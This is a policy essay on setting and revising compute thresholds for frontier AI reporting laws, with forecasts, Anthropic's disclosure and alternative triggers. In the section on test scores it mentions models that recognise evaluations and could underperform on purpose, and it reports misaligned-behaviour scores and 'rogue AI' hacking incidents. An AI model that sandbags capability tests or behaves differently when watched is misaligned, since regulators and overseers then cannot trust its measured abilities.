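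Compute from an abandoned run doesn't count toward the next model's total, but the run itself may still be reportable. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun training a frontier model, and in the EU, planning a run can trigger the duty to notify.

### Old models and other companies' models

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, and counts any later development by the same developer, before or after release, as part of the same model. A new version number therefore does not reset the count, and a model can cross the threshold long after people have started using it. SB 53 also adds the compute from later training to that of the original run.

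Neither text makes it fully clear how to count compute when a developer makes several versions of one base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to make each of five specialised versions. Including the base model, each version took 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the whole family took 1.05 × 10^26. The Commission's broad idea of a "model" could support using the family total. It would be simpler to count, for each finished version, only the compute that went into that version and its base model. The Frontier Model Forum addresses only the paperwork, proposing that developers report just the best version of each base model in a set period, such as six months.

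When a developer merges several models into one, the Commission adds up their training compute. Erben and colleagues would do the same for most mergers, counting the compute of any shared ancestor only once. But if a developer starts a mixture of experts from ten existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They admit that this could let developers hide compute, so adding up the compute of all ten models seems safer.

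The rules differ most on modification by another company. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the stricter class.

California's wording leaves a gap. Suppose the developer in the example stops after pretraining, at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and releases the model's weights. Another company then trains the model for a further 10^25 FLOP. The model's training has now used more than 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But a frontier *developer* is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has. Under a literal reading, neither would have to report.

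California's vetoed SB 1047 used a simpler, fixed threshold. As Pistillo and colleagues describe it, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a separate covered model. The Commission prefers a proportion of the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. That makes sense for a law covering models of many sizes, but a regime for a few giant models could use a fixed amount, which a company could apply without knowing the confidential training compute of another company's model.

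### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store numbers at lower precision, using fewer bits, and halving the bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation the same at any precision, and SB 53 has no weighting either. The technical case for counting this way is fairly strong. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

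The main danger is using the wrong peak speed. The figure of 989 trillion operations a second is for 16-bit arithmetic. If the 25,000 chips in the example had run at 40% of their 8-bit peak, they would have performed about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in the same 100 days. A developer that mistakenly used the 16-bit speed for that run would report half the true number.

A shared rule should also refer simply to "operations", as Heim advised the EU in 2024. The AI Act's threshold is set in floating-point operations, which leaves room to argue that integer arithmetic falls outside it. SB 53's threshold explicitly includes both integer and floating-point operations.

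### A rule with less to argue about

The best starting point for a shared rule is the Commission's broad count, with a few changes. Developers would count every operation used to train the model or generate training data for it, whether or not they kept the data. For each version of the model, they would count from the first pretraining run, and they would count operations equally at every numerical precision. They would exclude tests, failed experiments and the training of other models, except models merged into this one. For purchased data, they would name the supplier and give a compute figure only if they had one.

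This would require more record-keeping than SB 53 does, but fewer judgements about how to classify a piece of work. California could move closer to it by changing its definition of a frontier model. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to that definition, considering whether it is simple to apply and whether outsiders can verify it.

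Exempting small items from the count can let a run near the threshold go unreported. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. In the worked example, reinforcement learning is 13% of the final total, so the company could use the 20% exemption to leave it out and stay under the threshold. That exemption is reasonable for a run far below the threshold, but it shouldn't apply to one close to it.

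Even a perfect definition would leave some error in the estimate. The Commission accepts a margin of 30%, partly because developers have to make their first estimate before training starts, so a model reported at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^26. Two honest companies with identical runs could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a company that wanted to stay below it could choose the assumptions that gave the lowest estimate. Outside checks can catch some of that, but it would help if companies gained nothing from a slightly lower estimate.

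Governments could require developers to send a short notice once a model's estimated training compute reaches three-quarters of the threshold, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations for a threshold of 10^26. A model estimated just below that level would still be under the threshold if its actual compute were 30% higher than the estimate. The notice would give the results of both estimation methods and the main assumptions, and the higher result would determine whether the full reporting duty applied.

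Companies could fairly object that the notice level lowers the threshold by a quarter. They could also dispute whether a run reaches that level, but reaching it would only require them to send a page or two of figures. In the worked example, every estimate from 8.5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 is above the notice level, so the authority would learn of the run whichever way the company counted.

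## Setting the number and revising it

Existing laws put the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A government that wanted to cover as few companies as possible might prefer 10^27. The threshold that would suit rival governments depends on which companies are above each one now and how quickly that will change.

### Who is above each threshold

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so the public figures are mainly estimates by Epoch AI. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains the 33 models from 12 developers mentioned earlier. Seven developers are American and account for 26 models, eight of them from OpenAI. Three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), with four models between them. The others are Mistral in France, with two, and the Saudi oil company Aramco, with one. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP, though it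 can't confidently rule out that they are above it.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from how much other models needed to get similar test scores. When its researchers tried this on models whose compute they already knew, they were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. Their estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. A developer with unusually efficient methods gets good scores from little compute, so outsiders will tend to overestimate how much it used.

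Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. A later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is at about 9.4 × 10^26 in data charted by Our World in Data. All three developers are American. The highest estimate for a Chinese model on the list is 3.6 × 10^25, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, but a Chinese developer could easily have passed 10^26 in the year and a half since the list ended.

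If no Chinese company has crossed 10^26, then under a shared regime with that threshold, American companies would file all the reports and the United States would learn nothing about China. Chinese models are good enough for that to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at hacking tasks in October 2026 came from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and was six to seven months behind the best closed models. By mid-2025, both countries already had several companies above 10^25.

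No public estimate puts a model's training compute above 10^27 operations, though the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is close enough that the true figure could exceed that, given the margin of error. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, contains a guess that Anthropic's Mythos was among the first models large enough to make use of 10^27 operations. That guess is about the model's size and doesn't show that Anthropic used that much compute to train it. A threshold of 10^27 might be the easiest of the three to agree on, but only because it might produce no reports.

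### What forecasters expected

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning based their forecast on the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Companies would use the rest to run models for customers and to do research.

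Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of the compute, and models ten to a hundred times smaller used most of the rest. A program filled each size band with models of random size until the compute for that band ran out. They ran the program 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the size of the largest run and the split between bands, to get a range as well as a middle estimate.

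| Threshold | Public estimates | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 models from 12 developers by mid-2025 | 77 models (51 to 119) | 165 models (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | Includes Grok-3, GPT-6 Astra and perhaps Claude Opus 4 | 24 models (12 to 38) | 81 models (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | None | 2 models (0 to 5) | 27 models (9 to 56) |

The forecasts in the table are medians with 90% ranges, and they count every model released up to the given date. They include models from anywhere in the world, so they overstate how many would fall under a single jurisdiction's law.

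Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast. That seems too strong, because they built the model using data from those same years.

The forecast has held up reasonably well at 10^25. It predicted 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had found 33 by the middle of that year, with 22 more in doubt. Public estimates put no models above 10^27, which is within the forecast range for 2026. The forecast is much harder to check at 10^26, the threshold most of the laws use, because many models have no public compute figure and the existing figures change. Kumar and Manning cite a count of two models above 10^26 in April 2025. Epoch AI's later list also has two, but one of them, Claude Opus 4, came out in May, so Epoch AI has apparently lowered its estimate for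 one of the original two.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high one of 80. The middle forecast rises to 235 by 2030. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions built on it as one model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

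The agreement between the two forecasts offers limited reassurance, because both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database and assume that companies with more compute will use much of it for bigger training runs. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 gave a reason to doubt that assumption.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many used considerably less, even with reinforcement learning included. Kaplan made the same point in an article that day.

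McCandlish attributed the gains largely to better algorithms. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that Anthropic did not say which new methods went into which models or how much each helped. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that even this much openness would put the company at some disadvantage to its competitors, but thought the matter had become too important to keep secret.

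The word "most" is imprecise, and Anthropic's 2026 releases included small, cheap models such as Haiku 5.5, which nobody would have expected to come near 10^26. The important part of the claim is that some of the leading models were below 10^26 too.

The largest models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of AI models, points out in a comment on backslashN's post that the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26. On that reading, the models below the threshold would include several earlier versions of Opus, which were among the best available when they came out.

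The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal models from August, September and November that appear in charts Anthropic published with Kaplan's article. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own capabilities index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. This is the kind of model a government would most want to know about, but the disclosure does not show whether its training used more than 10^26 operations.

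Distillation could also hide some compute. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If it did, and if Anthropic counted compute the way the European Commission does, the compute used to train Mythos would not appear in the total for Opus.

The disclosure was nonetheless a bad result for outside estimators. Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After the disclosure, Nesov's guess fell to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. Using the formula from the previous section, that comes to:

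6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The revised figure is about a quarter of the old one and falls below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 also looks doubtful now, although that model dates from 2025 and McCandlish's statement doesn't cover it. An authority that used outside estimates to find companies that hadn't reported could have wrongly accused Anthropic.

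Capable models trained with less compute seriously weaken a rule set at 10^26. SB 53's publication duty doesn't apply to a model below 10^26, however capable it is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer might never exceed 10^26 in a single run and still stay at the frontier indefinitely, even without slowing itself down. It would still need compute, but would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead of one enormous run.

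The gap has already mattered. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. IT之家 reports that, according to McCandlish, the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, because they relied on the compute threshold.

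Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to that figure. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures to confirm this, but the rule it proposes would still cover more of its own models.

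### How a fixed number drifts

A fixed threshold covers more companies as budgets grow and misses increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, after $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 0.2% of what Anthropic now spends in a year. The company could afford hundreds of such runs, so it must be keeping most of its models below 10^26 by choice. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which will put runs of this size within reach of many more companies.

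Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take:

- 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year
- 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore extend its usefulness by about 15 months. After that, a new model as capable as one that takes 10^26 to train today would take less than 10^25.

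Other estimates are much lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

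Their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10^26, and left out reinforcement learning. Both limitations probably make their figure too low for today's leading models. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones.

If part of the gain appears only in very large runs, the sixfold figure would also overstate how fast the downward drift is, because a developer that cuts its run from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 would lose some of that gain.

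| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han, small runs) | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 2.5-fold (a doubling every nine months) | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

Every row starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold would stop covering that capability well before most laws come up for reform.

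Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence so far for Sara Hooker's 2024 warning about fixed thresholds. It also weakens Heim and Koessler's reply that a threshold is only a first filter, because a filter is much less useful if it misses some of the most capable models, which nobody will then examine.

A better reply is that compute still limits what developers can do at any given moment. In Nesov's hypothetical example, Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods of 2026 are three times as efficient. A developer using those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match its successor. McCandlish shows how much a threshold of 10^26 can miss and wants governments to look at capabilities and at how far AI is speeding up research, but still wants to keep a compute threshold and lower it. Hooker's argument is fairly weak against a number that an authority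 can change, though it is strong against one that stays the same for years.

### Leaving the number alone, or changing it on a schedule

A fixed threshold would be sensible for an agreement meant to last a year or two. Governments only have to agree on it once, companies know years ahead which training runs they must report, and no government can accuse another of changing it to favor its own industry. Over a longer period, the reports would cover more and more ordinary models and fewer of the small, efficient ones that might matter.

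A schedule written into the agreement would keep much of that certainty. For example, the threshold could halve every January. But it is hard to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall. To keep the number of companies covered roughly steady, it would have to rise with the size of training runs, which has grown about 4.3-fold a year. Starting from 10^26, it would reach about 1.8 × 10^27 after two years. To keep covering the same capability at Ho and colleagues' rate, it would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 over the same period. These figures are more than 600 times apart, so no schedule can satisfy both aims.

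Getting the rate wrong would also be harmful. If governments lowered the threshold sixfold a year when progress was actually 1.9-fold a year, then after two years the threshold would be ten times lower than it needed to be, and many companies with unremarkable models would be filing reports. A schedule is therefore safer as a fallback for years when governments fail to agree on anything better.

### Following the largest run

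Another option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's sketch, the regulator looks up the largest run to date at the start of each three-month period. Any model trained in that period with at least a tenth of that run's compute has to be reported, including one that sets a new record.

Their forecast for this rule is much steadier. The median is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. If the rule covered only models within a factor of about three of the largest, the median would be 6 to 8. Widening that to a factor of about thirty would raise the median to 20 to 24.

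These figures each count a single year, while the 165 models forecast above 10^25 include every model released up to the end of 2028, so comparing them directly exaggerates the advantage of the relative rule. For 2028 alone, the forecast is about 15 new models under the relative rule, about 34 above 10^26 and about 48 above 10^25. That is still a large difference for a regulator with a small staff. The yearly count under the relative rule also varied more in the past than it does in the forecast. From 2020 to 2023, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11.

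A relative threshold depends on the company that uses the most compute, so it could exempt more efficient rivals from reporting. That is a problem even though it otherwise seems close to ideal for a regime meant to cover only the leaders. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, the threshold today would be 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same as the 10^26 threshold that already misses capable Claude models. If the largest run then grew 4.3-fold in a year, the threshold would rise to about 4 × 10^26, and a developer that kept up with the frontier through better methods would be far below it.

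The authority would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies treat as a secret. It could learn this from their reports, but publishing a threshold of exactly one-tenth would reveal the size of that run. Rounding the threshold would help a little. In a regime with two rival governments, each would have to accept a threshold based on the other's unpublished numbers.

### Giving the decision to an expert body

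Existing laws mostly leave revision to officials but let politicians block changes. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold as technology develops, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Kumar and Manning note that the number can move in either direction. After an amendment, the European Parliament and the governments of the member states have three months to object, and can extend that to six. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a capability that took 10^25 operations would need only about 4 × 10^24 six months later. That delay is tolerable. The larger weakness is that the Commission can leave the number unchanged, as it had done up to October 2026.

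California's arrangement is slower because the Department of Technology's yearly review, first due by January 2027, can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature must then enact. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a new threshold proposed in the first review would probably not apply before 2028. If the department chose the threshold to catch a particular level of capability, and the compute needed to reach that level fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be six times too high when it took effect. The yearly review is still valuable because it requires the department to examine the evidence in public, and the first one comes within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure.

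*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that the choice of which companies SB 53 should cover will help shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also notes that New York and Illinois modelled their frameworks on California's. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and the others stayed at 10^26, the three states' laws would lose one of the few things they have in common.

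An expert body would face a harder version of the same problem in a regime shared by rivals. If every government had to approve each change, any one of them could block an update to an outdated threshold. A government whose companies trained models especially efficiently would have a good reason to do so. But if the experts could choose any threshold they liked, few governments would sign up.

As a compromise, governments could agree on a range in advance, such as 10^24 to 10^26, and let the experts choose a number within it once a year. The experts' choice would take effect unless governments on both sides rejected it. Each government would then know the lowest threshold it might have to accept, and neither could block a change alone. The experts would need the confidential compute figures from the reports and the results of capability tests to identify models that were among the best of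 their day but fell below the threshold. They would also need another way to learn about those models, because a compute threshold alone wouldn't require developers to report them.

The best starting number within that range is probably 10^25. EU law already uses it, it would cover companies from both the United States and China, and it should catch most of the leading models that a threshold of 10^26 misses. How many it would catch is uncertain, because "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or something close to 10^25. An expert body with the real figures could settle that in its first year.

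Training runs of 10^25 FLOP are cheap enough that within a few years the rule could cover companies that nobody thinks of as frontier developers. Raising the threshold would exclude them, but it would also exclude efficient developers such as Anthropic. It makes more sense to keep the compute threshold low and use a separate company-level test to exempt the small ones.

A change to the threshold should come with a few months' notice and apply only to training runs that begin after it takes effect. A company could fairly object to learning halfway through a run that it now owed a report. This exemption should expire, perhaps after a year. Otherwise a developer could start a run just before the threshold fell, keep training the same model for years, and never have to report it.

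## Triggers other than training compute

Lawmakers can change what a threshold measures as well as its level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised them to keep that option open, and people have since proposed triggers based on test scores, pretraining loss, revenue and research spending. In a regime that rival governments share, the trigger should be hard for companies to game and should cover only a few of them. Developers should know before training whether it applies, and outsiders should be able to check. Training compute is predictable and fairly easy to check, but an efficient developer can now stay below 10^26 without trying to.

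### Test scores

The obvious alternative is to test what models can do, but a single test goes out of date. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, came out in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A law written in 2023 with a trigger of 85% would have singled out the leading models at the time, but it would probably cover many ordinary models now.

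A composite index lasts longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, based on Ho and colleagues' work, uses item response theory, a method from exam design for comparing people who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability score C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. A computer then finds the values that best fit this formula to all the known results:

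expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks on it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, notes that a model doesn't have to take every test, so an authority could replace an exhausted benchmark with a harder one without starting again. The choice of benchmarks still matters. Anthropic's internal version of the index relies mostly on the company's private tests, and *Epoch AI*, a page on the same site, warns against comparing that version's scores with the public ones. Rival governments would need a single index, built on tests that neither side's companies had seen.

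Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that American law should define frontier models by capability and update the definition regularly. One way is to cover every model within 10 points of the best. 机器之心 gives scores on Anthropic's index of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, 177.4 for Opus 5.5, 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 169.9 for Fable 5, which came out in June. If only released models count, the threshold is 169.4 and all four are covered. If Anthropic's unreleased November model, which scores 186.3, also counts, the threshold rises to 176.3. Fable 5 is then excluded and Astra is still covered by a tenth of a point, although Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the public ones. To set the threshold properly, an authority would already have to know about the unreleased models it wants companies to report.

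The band would also have to be wide enough to include developers on both sides. Anthropic's best released score rose by 9.5 points between June and November, or about 2 points a month. A developer six or seven months behind, as Zhipu was on hacking tasks, would trail by 11 to 13 points and would not have to report.

Timing is a bigger problem. By the time training ends and the scores come in, thieves may be able to steal the model and the company may be using it for its own research. Developers can forecast scores, but if the duty to report depended on a forecast, a company could avoid it by predicting low scores.

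Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what governments fear, but they make a worse trigger than general tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Such simulations are slow and expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. They have less reason to avoid general tests, because high scores help to sell models.

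Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic recently ran an automated check for bad behaviour on four Claude models, and the best-behaved, Fable 5.2, also scored highest for awareness of being tested. The check measured behaviour rather than ability, but a model that recognises a test of ability could hold back on purpose, and then even an honest company would report too low a score. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in early 2025 that capability tests were not on track to play the role governments expected.

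### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is available earlier than most test scores, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It shows how well the raw model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

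*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers be compared by loss. It included OpenAI's own figures, even though these show competitors where the company stands. As Kaplan describes the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Each limit would be a cap, but the same number could trigger a report.

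Loss is an attractive trigger because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as test scores do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) studied OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At least for OpenAI, this makes the view in Caputo (2025) look premature. Caputo saw growing evidence in early 2025 that the era of pretraining was ending, with serious consequences for rules built on it.

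The published loss figures can't serve as a shared threshold yet. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that scores also vary with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's scale and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's, yet the two models are only 3 points apart on Anthropic's capabilities index. Governments would have to agree on a common test text and a way to adjust for tokenizers, then get access to each raw model to run the test.

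Kaplan's reply in December accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. One is that it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His figures make this point very clearly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
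| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only models from the same company can be compared. A reporting threshold of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

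Kaplan also objects that developers can easily make loss look worse while keeping the finished model just as good. They could change how they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. Customers never see the loss, but to look worse on a capabilities index, a company must weaken its product or lie. That comparison holds for models on sale but is less convincing for internal models, which have no customers.

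The remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with rewards). 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. In the automated check above, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because of Fable's awareness of tests.

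This last objection is weak against a reporting rule, since few companies would redesign their training to avoid filling in a form. The other two apply in full. A company could keep its loss slightly above the threshold without redesigning anything, and the threshold would be in the wrong place anyway. Loss would be more useful as a figure that companies include in their reports than as the trigger for reporting.

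### Revenue and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, mainly because AI products change so quickly. A drug regulator can approve one product at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Bank regulators supervise the whole institution, because a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

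Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also have a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together, and a rule that covered only the stronger model would miss the combined risk.

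Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company sets its budget before it trains a model, so it would know early that the rule applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. They expect that number to change far more slowly than the models do, which would spare governments frequent arguments over the threshold.

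Revenue is easier to look up than research spending, but it would be a poor main trigger. It would miss a laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing, and it would capture large companies in unrelated businesses, such as supermarket chains. California sensibly uses its $500 million revenue test only to protect start-ups from the heaviest duties of SB 53.

Spending is harder to check because Google and ByteDance do many kinds of research, and their published accounts don't show how much they spent on general-purpose AI. Someone also has to decide how to price chips a company already owns and how to count engineers who divide their time between projects. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such rules, meant to limit gaming, keep the rules consistent across jurisdictions and avoid discouraging safety work. If safety spending counted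 toward the $1 billion threshold, a company just below it might cut its safety team to stay there.

A company could also move research to an affiliate or pay its staff in shares. Exchange rates also make the threshold unfair between countries, since $1 billion pays for more engineers in Hangzhou than in San Francisco. But these tricks only help companies near the threshold, and the leaders are far above it. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $1 billion on compute and related infrastructure about every nine days. Some of that went on serving customers, but no plausible accounting would bring its research spending below $1 billion a year.

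### California's SB 27

A new California bill combines spending with compute. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would go much further than reporting by capping the share of computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research and making companies wait before using a new model in that research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill's targets as the five fastest-moving labs.

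The bill covers a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that another bill introduced that day, AB 1, would lower the threshold in SB 53 to the same 10^25 FLOP.

Some of SB 27's supporters doubt that its $1 billion trigger will work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) advised one of the bill's sponsors and want it to pass. In *Analyzing SB 27*, they point out that the trigger counts only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $5 billion, with $4.2 billion of it on smaller models, would count as spending $800 million and fall outside the bill.

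The cap and the waiting period both exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a covered company could do its research with those models. Lifland and colleagues think training methods already improve fast enough for a new model below that threshold to beat the older, larger models that the waiting period would leave available. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also worry that start-ups could do the restricted research with a big lab's models and that the results would get back to the lab.

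A reporting rule gives companies much less reason to rearrange their work, because they gain so little by escaping it. It still shouldn't apply only to companies with both high spending and a large model, since a company can then escape by avoiding either one. The spending counted should include all research on general-purpose AI, whatever the size of the models.

### Compute used after training

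Training thresholds also leave out inference compute, the computation a model does when people use it. More inference compute can make a model much more capable without changing the model itself. *Beyond Training* compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference compute.

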